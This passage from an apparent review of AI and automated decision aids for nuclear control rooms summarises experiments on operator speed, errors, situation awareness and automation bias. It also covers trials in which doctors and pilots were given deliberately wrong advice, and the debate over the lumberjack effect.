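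A later experiment tested a narrower decision, the choice of abnormal operating procedure, where picking the wrong one wastes time. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the test, in which an aid identified the right procedure. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to new operators', who had passed a qualification test. With the aid, they decided 25 per cent faster, made 25 per cent fewer errors and were 18 per cent more accurate.

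If the last two figures are proportional changes in the same set of decisions, the students chose the wrong procedure about 42 per cent of the time without the aid and 31 per cent with it. This is a rough inference, because the figures may count different things. Licensed operators presumably make this mistake far less often, so the same aid would have fewer errors to correct.

### The EGIS experiments

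Some of the most detailed figures come from South Korea. After a trip at an APR1400, a Korean reactor design, the crew works through standard post-trip actions and then diagnostic steps that lead to the recovery procedure for the accident. The Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS) covers both stages. It reads live plant data, displays only the steps that still need action, and diagrams how each failed component affects the plant's safety functions. After the operator finishes these steps, a neural network proposes a diagnosis.

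*Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations* (Kang and Lee, 2024) reports a test of EGIS at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology with 17 undergraduate and graduate nuclear engineering students. Eight used EGIS and nine used paper procedures, all on the Compact Nuclear Simulator from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. Observers recorded errors with check sheets and video.

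| Measure | EGIS (8 students) | Paper (9 students) | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the initial response | 2 min 47 s | 15 min 21 s | Very unlikely |
| Tasks skipped | 1 (0.56%) | 5 (2.48%) | Easily (p ≈ 0.22) |
| Wrong diagnoses | 0 of 8 | 2 of 9 | Easily (p ≈ 0.47) |

The two p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. If EGIS made no difference to the diagnoses, the same two of the 17 students would have been wrong whichever group they joined. There are 136 ways to pick two students out of 17. In 36 of them, both students are in the paper group, which is what happened. In another 28, both are in the EGIS group, a less likely split in the opposite direction. The two-sided p-value includes both cases, so it is 64 out of 136, or 0.47. An aid with no effect would therefore produce a split at least this uneven almost half the time.

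The same error rates in a larger experiment would have been stronger evidence of a difference. With 23 students in each group, no wrong diagnoses in one group and five in the other would give a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The skipped tasks are also weak evidence. The percentages imply about 22 tasks per student, or roughly 180 tasks with EGIS and 200 with paper. Fisher's test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.22, and even that is too low, because the test treats each task as independent when one confused student can skip several.

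The time difference, by contrast, is unlikely to be due to chance. Kang and Lee give averages without the spread around them, but with groups this small, individual times would need a standard deviation of about 12 minutes before a gap of 12 and a half minutes looked like chance. That much spread is hardly possible in a group whose average was under three minutes.

Much of the time saved probably came from the software doing work that the student would otherwise have done. A student working from paper has to read every step, find the instrument, compare the reading with the limit and decide whether the step applies. EGIS makes those comparisons and removes the steps that don't apply. The time saved is a benefit as long as the software reads the plant correctly, but it isn't evidence that the students thought faster or understood more.

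The students with EGIS also reported a lighter workload, 1.9 compared with 5.8 without it, on a scale where higher is worse. In a questionnaire, they rated themselves better on two aspects of situation awareness (knowing the plant's present state, what it means and where it is heading), but eye-tracking showed no significant difference. Participants also worried that EGIS could reduce their overall awareness. Kang and Lee argue that lower awareness might not matter much during the initial response if the diagnosis is reliable, though it would matter in the longer recovery. They did not test what happens when the diagnosis is unreliable.

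A second test used a fuller version of EGIS that also covers the recovery. In *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs*, Kang and Lee had seven graduate students handle a loss of coolant, once with paper and once with EGIS. The students took an average of 24 minutes 8 seconds with paper and 12 minutes 30 seconds with EGIS (p = 0.0017). They made eight errors with paper and none with EGIS.

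Those error counts are not comparable, because Kang and Lee scored 36 tasks per student in the paper condition but six in the EGIS condition. Of the other 30, they could not observe 27 when students used EGIS, and they left out the three diagnostic tasks because they assumed that an AI model would perform them. On the six tasks scored in both conditions, the students made two errors in 42 attempts with paper and none in 42 with EGIS, a difference that would arise by chance about half the time. One student made five of the eight errors across all the scored tasks, and four students made none.

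This test also included a version of EGIS that displayed the task list without the overview of the plant's condition. *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Prototype Dynamic Emergency Operating Procedure System* (Kang, Koo and Lee, 2025) reports an average of 13 minutes 16 seconds for that version, so the task list accounted for nearly all the time saved. The overview seems to have helped students understand the state of the plant. The researchers asked 12 questions about it, including which values were steady and which were drifting, with 1.0 as a perfect score. Students averaged 0.73 with paper, 0.82 with the task list and 0.93 with the full display. Only the difference between paper and the full display was statistically significant. When students rated their own awareness, however, they gave both versions of EGIS significantly higher ratings than paper.

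### Better performance with less awareness

A Chinese experiment found the opposite effect on awareness. *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared three versions of the same emergency procedures with different degrees of automation. The first was on paper, and the second showed the same pages on a screen with links between them. The third also displayed the readings and controls needed for the current step. None diagnosed the accident for the operator.

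Twenty nuclear engineering students, none of whom had operated a plant, used all three versions in random order. They had three hours of training and at least three practice runs. The simulated accident was a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets reactor coolant leak into the steam side of the plant and, if the crew responds too slowly, out into the environment. Once during each run, the experimenter froze the screens for three minutes and asked questions about the plant.

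The students performed best with the most automated version, scoring 21.9 points higher than with paper and reporting less mental load. But their awareness scores, based on the share of questions answered correctly, were about 0.17 lower. They were worse at reporting current readings and at predicting what the plant would do next. Their understanding of what the readings meant did not change significantly, and Qing and colleagues suggest it drew on knowledge the students already had.

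Qing and colleagues think the display drew the students' attention to one screen. That screen showed everything they needed for the current step, so they looked less at the other three. With paper, they had to search for each reading and saw more of the plant as they did so. Interviews also suggested that the easier work left students less inclined to analyse and predict. A crew could therefore carry out each step of a procedure well and still be slow to notice a second failure elsewhere.

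The difference from the EGIS result may be due to how the aids are designed. EGIS shows an overview of the plant beside the task list, and students' answers to questions about the plant improved significantly only with the version that included the overview. However, this evidence comes from seven students, and the two teams used different questions and different accidents. The self-ratings from the EGIS experiments do little to settle the question, because a person who has missed something on another screen does not know to give themselves a lower rating.

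### More help with easy faults than with hard ones

For the largest of these experiments, reported in *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering master's students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant rather than a nuclear one. They analysed data from 87 of them. The experiment's design separates the effect of the AI from the effect of putting procedures on a screen.

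The participants formed four groups, each with more support than the last. The first had paper procedures and an unfiltered stream of alarms. The second had paper procedures and alarms sorted by importance, and the third had the sorted alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth also had an AI aid that detected the fault early, warned of its consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps for the current situation.

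Every operator faced three faults. In the first, a storage tank's automatic pressure control failed. In the second, the tank's nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a slow backup. The third and hardest was a cooling failure that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off many alarms. The operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a field worker could repair the fault.

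With the two tank faults, the AI group reacted and recovered faster and set off fewer alarms than the group that had only on-screen procedures. With the nitrogen failure, they also adjusted the pump more accurately and kept the tank in a safer condition. But with the cooling failure, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues conclude that operators should not rely too heavily on such an aid in very demanding situations.

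The AI made successful operators quicker, but the share of people who failed to control the fault did not differ significantly between these two groups in any scenario. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in failures.

Only sorting the alarms, which involves no AI advice, significantly changed the error rate. In the cooling failure, the group with sorted alarms failed less often than the group with unsorted ones (p = 0.034). The researchers ran 31 tests on that pair of groups, and one or two would probably pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, so this result needs repeating. It still suggests that a buyer should ask how much of an aid's benefit would come from a better alarm display alone.

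Abbas and colleagues analysed 47 participants on the same simulator and reported that those with the AI aid felt less workload and had better awareness. Their analysis comes from the same research project, so it adds little independent support.

### Licensed crews and language models

Idaho National Laboratory tested a prototype computerised operator support system (COSS) with licensed crews. The prototype was for the chemical and volume control system, which regulates the amount and chemistry of the reactor's cooling water. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017) describes how two three-person crews from a US utility used it in a full-scope simulator. The simulator's panels were touchscreens, so the researchers could switch between the plant's existing analogue layout and a mix of analogue and digital displays.

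The crews' comments exposed problems of style and gave the designers ideas for modernising control rooms. Student experiments cannot replace this feedback, because students do not know what an experienced operator expects to find on a panel. But two crews are too few to estimate an effect on errors. Even if both had handled every fault perfectly with COSS, licensed operators might well have done the same without it.

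Researchers have so far mostly tested language-model assistants without studying the people who use them. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected ChatGPT to a laboratory rig at Texas A&M University, in which electric heaters warm fluid circulating through three linked loops. Users ask questions in ordinary language, and the assistant answers from sensor readings and simulation results, with recommendations about safety. The team measured the accuracy of a separate neural network that predicts the rig's temperatures and found a typical error of 1.42°C. They expect the assistant to help operators make decisions, but testing that would require comparing operators working with and without it.

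*Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in a reactor simulator. In the first, the agent dealt with an abnormal concentration of boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. In the second, it wrote a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. Both experiments tested what the agent could do by itself. The agent can also execute commands, so it goes beyond decision support.

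*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) instead tests models on the operators' own examination, which covers subjects from reactor physics to emergency procedures, and applies the 80 per cent pass mark that human candidates must reach. This is a sensible check of a model's knowledge before it answers operators' questions. But it can't predict how a crew would use the answers, and a high score would give the crew more reason to accept them unchecked. The NRC also requires human candidates to pass an operating test, partly in a simulator, because it does not treat a written examination as proof that someone can run a plant.

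### Students, paper and short sessions

The experiments with the clearest numbers used students working alone. In a control room, a second operator or the shift technical advisor may catch a skipped step, so the aid may have prevented mistakes that a crew would have corrected anyway. Crews also have to talk while they work, and none of the student experiments tested whether an aid disrupts that.

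Both EGIS tests compared it with paper procedures. That is fair for a plant whose crews still use paper, but APR1400 crews, for whom the first version of EGIS was designed, already use computerised procedures. Kang and Lee point out that those procedures keep much of the structure of paper, so EGIS might still save time. The saving would probably be smaller than 12 and a half minutes. In the formaldehyde experiment, for example, the AI's benefit over on-screen procedures almost disappeared in the hardest scenario.

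In most cases, the people who built the aid also ran the test. They chose accidents that the aid could handle, which is reasonable for a first trial but probably inflates the results. DISKET is a partial exception, because one institute developed it and another tested it.

The sessions were also short. Students in the second EGIS test spent less than half an hour on each run, and the longest fault in the formaldehyde experiment lasted 18 minutes. Someone who has used an aid for an afternoon is still learning what it does and may check its advice out of curiosity. A short session cannot reproduce the experience of an operator who has less reason to check because the aid has been right for two years.

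None of these experiments included deliberately wrong advice from the aid, so the time savings are hard to interpret. Suppose two students receive the same correct diagnosis. One accepts it within ten seconds, while the other spends three minutes comparing it with the pressure and water-level readings. Both are right, but the first finishes sooner and reports an easier task, so deference counts as good performance. Some of the 12 and a half minutes saved with EGIS may have come from students checking less.

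## Testing operators with an aid that gives wrong advice

To test whether people catch an aid's errors, researchers make it give wrong advice on purpose and see how many people follow it. They have done this with doctors, pilots and students running simulated process plants. Wrong advice usually made people perform worse, often worse than people who had no advice. Experience reduced this effect in some experiments but did not reliably prevent it. No published experiment appears to have tested licensed nuclear crews this way with an AI aid.

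### How deference develops

In the first months after a diagnosis aid is installed, operators might compare every diagnosis with the panel. The readings match each time, so they come to trust the aid. On a busy shift, an operator also has to start a pump, finish a log entry and speak to a colleague waiting on the telephone. Checking a diagnosis that has always been right takes time from jobs that nobody else will do, so he starts looking at one reading instead of three, and later at none. Nothing goes wrong, which makes the checks seem unnecessary. Then the aid wrongly blames a faulty sensor for a falling water level in a steam generator. Two other sensors on the panel also show the level falling, but he has lost the habit of looking at them.

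*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, complacency comes from operators shifting their attention to the work that seems to need it rather than from laziness, and that shift is sensible for most of the time the aid is in use.

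An operator who skips checks can't discover that the aid was wrong unless something visible follows, and many wrong diagnoses do no harm because the fault was minor or somebody else fixed it. The operator's trust is based on the errors he has noticed, and the less he checks, the fewer he notices.

Some researchers think complacency gets too much of the blame. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that these errors often come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, and that the effect of computer advice varies with the case, the operator's skill and the design of the software. For example, an operator could carefully check all three level sensors, find the pattern confusing and then rely too heavily on the aid's advice.

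### Why a better aid's errors can be harder to catch

Suppose a check takes three minutes and always exposes a wrong diagnosis. If the aid is wrong once in ten cases, an operator who checks every case finds an average of one error per half hour of checking. If it is wrong once in a thousand, finding each error takes an average of 50 hours, so the check hardly ever seems worth doing even though it is just as effective.

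Operators also get less experience of a better aid's errors. An operator who sees 50 diagnoses a year from the more reliable aid has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no errors in two years (0.999^100). With the less reliable aid, the same operator would expect to see ten. The errors that remain in a better aid may also be more convincing, because developers find and remove the crude ones first. Testing will probably catch a wrong diagnosis that contradicts every instrument on the panel, but it might miss one that fits most of them.

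A more reliable aid can still be the better choice even if staff catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one aid makes 100 errors in 1,000 diagnoses and staff catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. A better aid makes ten errors in 1,000 and staff catch only three, so seven get through. The danger is that the plant plans as though staff would still catch 80 per cent, and so expects two errors to get through rather than seven.

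### Idaho's experiments with four levels of automation

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments that Idaho National Laboratory ran on how well people cope when equipment or automation fails. Participants ran an imaginary chemical plant that supplied two customers, and had to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within limits.

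The amount of automation varied across four modes. In manual mode, the participant did everything. In intermediate mode, the software warned that a value was about to leave its range and proposed a fix, which the participant could confirm or ignore. In adaptable mode, the participant chose which parts of the plant to hand over to the software. In automatic mode, the software ran the whole plant while the participant watched, ready to take over. Intermediate mode is closest to an aid that only advises, although the software also carried out any fix the participant confirmed.

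The 2014 experiment used 101 psychology students for about an hour each. It found no difference between the intermediate and adaptable modes, but Le Blanc and colleagues don't put much weight on that result. The students had little training, the plant needed constant adjustment, and many students lost control of the plant and never regained it.

For the 2015 experiment, the researchers recruited 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Before the scored runs, each had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. Each participant spent ten hours in total and used all four modes. In each 20-minute run, customers changed their orders twice and a pump developed a fault twice. Sometimes the automatic control failed, and sometimes the pump's flow began to fall with no explicit indication.

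| Mode | Seconds out of range in the minute after production resumed | Seconds out of range in the minute after a fault | Safety shutdowns per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

More automation reduced the time out of range after a customer changed an order but increased it after a pump failed. Compared with manual control, full automation cut 7 seconds after each order change and added about 11 after each fault. It would therefore reduce the total time out of range in the minutes after these events as long as there were fewer than about two faults for every three order changes, and real faults are much rarer than that. But the danger comes from the faults, and the participants met one about every ten minutes, so they had good reason to stay alert. Someone who had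 watched the same automation work for two years might well do worse.

Intermediate mode differed little from manual control. Participants using it were 1.3 seconds faster after a change of order and 1.2 seconds slower after a fault, and the rate of shutdowns was the same. This is mildly reassuring about software that proposes a fix and waits for approval. But the report gives no significance tests for these differences, and a gap of about a second is small when participants' average time out of range after a fault varied from 2 to 35 seconds.

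The shutdown figures are weaker evidence than they look because one participant accounted for roughly half of all the shutdowns that followed faults in the experiment, with 23 safety shutdowns after 29 faults.

The experiment also did not show clearly why automation hurt. Le Blanc and colleagues froze the screen three times in each run and asked questions about the plant. On recent events, participants scored nearly the same in manual mode (5.81 out of 6) as in automatic mode (5.73). When asked which values were currently out of range, they scored lowest in manual mode, perhaps because more values were out of range then and the question was harder. With practice, participants cut the average time out of range after a fault from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth.

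The researchers made pumps and controls fail but did not plant false advice, so these results mainly concern noticing a failure and recovering from it. When an aid confidently names the wrong fault, operators can believe the false diagnosis as well as miss the real fault.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested that situation with 56 engineering students. The students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves could stick or leak and sensors could fail. One group had no aid. The second group's aid diagnosed the fault, the third's also recommended actions, and the fourth's carried out the actions once the student approved. While diagnosing faults, the students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

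Checking a diagnosis usually meant opening two to four readings. Each was hidden until the student clicked on it, and then stayed visible for ten seconds. This lets researchers see whether someone who followed wrong advice had looked at the evidence against it.

When the aids worked, they improved performance and reduced workload. All three also produced complacency and automation bias, and the effect did not depend on how much of the task the aid performed. An aid that only gave a diagnosis was therefore no safer in this respect than one that also recommended a response. Only the most automated aid left students with problems when they had to work by hand again.

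Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with the same type of task. In one, 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and in the other 75 per cent did. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed. Only a minority of the people who had checked everything made the error. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were also more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them.

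Skipped checks don't explain every case in which people follow wrong advice. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that people made this mistake in three ways. Some left out part of the check, while others saw the contrary reading and discounted it. A few seem to have looked at the reading without taking it in. A control-room supervisor could notice that an operator had skipped a reading, but would find it harder to notice that he had looked at the right gauge and registered nothing.

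The same experiment suggested that one failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice does. This should help protect a crew from following wrong advice if its aid has recently made an obvious mistake, but it does little for a crew that has never seen its aid fail.

Wrong advice also appears to do more harm than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people repeatedly use a dependable aid in a process-control task, then made it fail for the first time. Accuracy fell much further when the aid gave a wrong answer than when it gave none. Operators who get no answer know they have to diagnose the fault themselves.

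### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine has the largest recent experiments, partly because researchers can give many doctors the same cases and compare their answers with a known diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each X-ray. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

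| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to Inside Precision Medicine, and still gave the wrong rating more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. The 37-point gap between their scores with correct and wrong suggestions probably reflects both help from the correct ones and harm from the wrong ones. The two effects can't be separated because the published summary gives no scores for the same radiologists working without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions that the system was simulated, so the figures show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from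 AI and can't be applied directly to practice.

For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of such a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

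The clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time without a model. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with an explanation. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding an explanation did not significantly reduce the loss.

If a fraction *p* of an aid's advice is as bad as the biased model's and the rest is as good as the ordinary model's, these figures imply an average change in accuracy of 2.9 × (1 − *p*) − 11.3 × *p*. The break-even point, where this change is zero, is *p* = 2.9 ÷ 14.2, or about 20 per cent. Below that, clinicians do better with the aid on average. The estimate is rough, since the ends of the confidence intervals give break-even points from 3 to 42 per cent. It also assumes that people defer equally to an aid that is often wrong and one that is rarely wrong, and that all errors matter equally. The second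 assumption is false for a nuclear plant, where twenty slightly faster repairs would not make up for one missed loss of cooling water.

Advice from language models has had similar effects. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 physicians. Those whose advice contained the planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9 per cent for those with sound advice.

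Those averages include the three cases where both groups had good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the group with planted errors must have scored about 62 per cent on the other three, so the drop on the cases with errors was nearer 23 points than 12. The trial had no group without AI, so this drop too combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. But it occurred even though the physicians were free to ignore the model, had other references, and had far more preparation than a plant is likely to give its engineers on a new search tool.

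People can also read the evidence correctly and still act on the machine's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. When trainees chose the right diagnostic category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3 per cent of evaluations. An operator might similarly report the steam generator level accurately but still follow the aid's advice to send for a technician to check the sensor. A test that measured only whether operators had noticed the reading would count that as a success.

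### Pilots, experience and second opinions

Aviation researchers found these errors in the 1990s, well before the current AI products. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator that displayed a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments showed no sign of fire. Some later remembered supporting signs that the simulator had never displayed. Such false memories are a problem for incident investigators, who often rely on what operators remember seeing.

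Manzey and colleagues describe another flight experiment, by Sarter and Schroeder, on ice forming on the wing or the tail. Wing and tail icing need different responses. One aid told pilots where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. With either aid, pilots made more correct decisions when it was accurate but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid. Errors did more harm when the aid also recommended a response. This conflicts with the life-support experiment, where the extra recommendation made no difference, so a buyer can't yet assume that an aid that only diagnoses will produce less deference.

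The evidence on experience is also mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, or bulging arteries, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers, the last result could easily be due to the particular people involved. A mark on an artery, which the reader can inspect, may also be easier to reject than a position on a graded scale. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the older research that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners.

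A second operator adds little protection against a wrong diagnosis if both operators trust the same screen for the same reason. If each caught the error half the time and their chances were independent, at least one would catch it three-quarters of the time. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation hadn't flagged, and just as likely to follow its directions when other instruments contradicted them. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias in both teams and individuals.

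A nuclear crew has more people and clearer roles than the two-person flight crews. The shift technical advisor's separate assessment could provide some of the independence that the flight crews lacked, as long as the advisor does not start from the same aid. If the aid's diagnosis appears on everyone's screen, all five people in a control room may settle on it without forming their own.

### What carries over to a control room

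The NRC has acknowledged that much of the basis for its human factors guidance comes from fields such as aviation and defence, and that only a limited amount comes from experiments in a nuclear setting. Borrowing from other fields is reasonable for the basic mechanism, since the same pattern has turned up in radiologists, pilots and students, but the percentages may not carry over to nuclear operators.

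Several features of a control room should make wrong advice easier to catch. Safety-related measurements come from more than one sensor, and the readings are always displayed, whereas the students with the life-support system had to open each one. Manzey and colleagues expected deference to depend on how much effort a check takes, and glancing at the next gauge takes very little. Unlike a radiologist, a crew that can't decide between two explanations can also trip the reactor to put it in a safer state before settling the diagnosis.

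Redundant instruments help only if someone compares them. At Three Mile Island, evidence that the relief valve was open was available throughout the accident. An aid that combines several sensors into one status light may hide a disagreement between them that would have warned the crew, and an aid that reads the same faulty sensor as the panel will show the same error.

Written procedures offer another check, because they tell operators to check specific instruments whatever the aid advises. This protection is strongest after a trip, when the crew works from symptoms. Before a trip, a wrong diagnosis can lead the supervisor to the wrong abnormal procedure. The protection also depends on the crew seeing the whole procedure. A display such as EGIS, which removes steps that its software classifies as unnecessary, could remove the step that would have exposed the software's error.

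Procedures may bias decisions as well. Andersen et al. (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, examined this with data from five crews of licensed operators in simulated emergencies that went beyond their procedures. In such situations, a crew would most want advice from an aid but would have the least written guidance to check it against.

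Control room crews and engineers face different time pressures. When the steam generator level is falling, the crew may have only a minute or two to compare sensors before the reactor trips. The engineer with the warm feedwater pump has three weeks, but also a queue of other warnings and little reason to reopen one that the aid has classified as harmless. The medical experiments gave participants written cases and an hour or so to work through them, which is more like the engineer's job than the crew's. Most attention goes to the control room, but an engineer usually works through such a warning alone, without a second operator or a procedure read aloud.

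The aids in these experiments were also wrong more often than a plant would accept. The mammography system was wrong in 12 of 40 cases and the altered ChatGPT advice in three of six. Participants therefore had more chances to become suspicious than an operator would, which suggests that the experiments understate deference to a reliable aid. On the other hand, no participant faced a real patient or reactor, and people may check more carefully when a mistake has consequences. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

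There is little evidence from nuclear operators themselves beyond the 1989 remark about Halden's operators and DISKET. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) reports the closest recent test, which used false instrument readings rather than AI advice. Its single two-person licensed crew and the automatic safety systems together kept the simulated plant safe. Larger experiments with licensed crews have studied automation more generally. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used a full-scope simulator to test for the lumberjack effect, the pattern in Idaho's figures in which more automation helps more in routine operation and hurts more when it fails.

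## Judging whether laboratory findings apply to licensed crews

Most of the people who followed wrong advice in those experiments were students, doctors or pilots. Whether licensed nuclear crews would do the same depends partly on how far the lumberjack effect extends. In this effect, more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails, much as a taller tree falls harder. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether it holds for professionals in realistic control rooms.

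### Eighteen experiments, mostly with students

The main statistical support for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported how large their effects were, so the analysts ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment, ranked the results wherever differences were statistically significant, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose at every step up in automation, −1 means it fell at every step, and 0 means it showed no consistent change.

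| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The benefit is much better established than the harm. The p-values for the harm are one-sided, meaning they come from testing only for a change in the expected direction. A two-sided test would double them, to about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness.

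The breakdown row covers people who had to take over by hand when the automation stopped working, which is a different problem from wrong advice. When people followed a wrong recommendation, the analysts counted it as evidence of lost situation awareness, so no row separately measures the harm caused by deference.

The harm looked far greater in six experiments that compared software that only analysed information with software that also chose an action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1.00. Manzey's group in Berlin ran both, so the result is a narrow basis for a rule about how much to automate.

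In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Halden, object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of the four recruited military personnel for tasks that were outside their expertise or only partly within it. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Wherever these four experiments measured situation awareness or performance after a breakdown, more automation made no significant difference.

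That is weaker evidence against the effect than it sounds, because the ranking method counts any difference that isn't statistically significant as zero. One of the military experiments had six participants, and the other had three in each condition. In three of the four experiments, the results were in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.16. The fourth is the icing experiment, in which pilots did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. It has no entry under performance after a breakdown, presumably because the aid gave wrong advice but never broke down. So the comparison leaves out the result from professionals that is most like an AI aid giving a wrong diagnosis.

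### A stuck valve at Halden

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reanalysed an experiment that Halden had run with licensed crews in 2002 for other purposes. Eight three-person crews used a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, starting with manual operation. The software did more of the procedure at each higher degree.

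Each run began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that each relief valve shut afterwards. One relief valve stayed open, much as the relief valve had at Three Mile Island. The software could not continue because the conditions for the next step were not met, and the crew was expected to close a block valve in the same line. A second problem then made the relief system open again. Depending on the run, this was an electrical fault, a leak in one of two places or the loss of a condenser cooling pump. Finally, the reactor tripped automatically, the relief valves opened once more, and the crew had to deal with the stuck one again.

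If the lumberjack effect applied, crews with more automation should have handled the stuck valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect of automation on how quickly or how well the crews responded, or on their workload. On the experiment's own measure, situation awareness improved as automation increased.

Two other experiments are consistent with this but provide only weak evidence. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe a test in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, where automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect when something failed. The participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, and the published statistics imply there were only about six. They worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. In a 2009 Halden study, automation took a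 simulated plant from a cold start to half power, with crews supporting it when systems failed. The researchers flagged 17 episodes in which operators had probably lost track of what the plant was doing. After experts reviewed these episodes, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

### What the Halden experiment could detect

Christopher Wickens, who introduced the lumberjack comparison, replied in 2020 with Onnasch and two other colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They welcomed the use of professionals but argued that the experiment could not support so strong a conclusion.

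Their most important objection is that the valve failed while the procedure software kept working. They wanted to see crews whose software suddenly became unavailable, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a critical condition. Working software that helps crews manage faults might well improve their handling of a stuck valve. In 2024, a critic who agreed with most of the reply rejected this point because many real automation failures also begin with a fault elsewhere.

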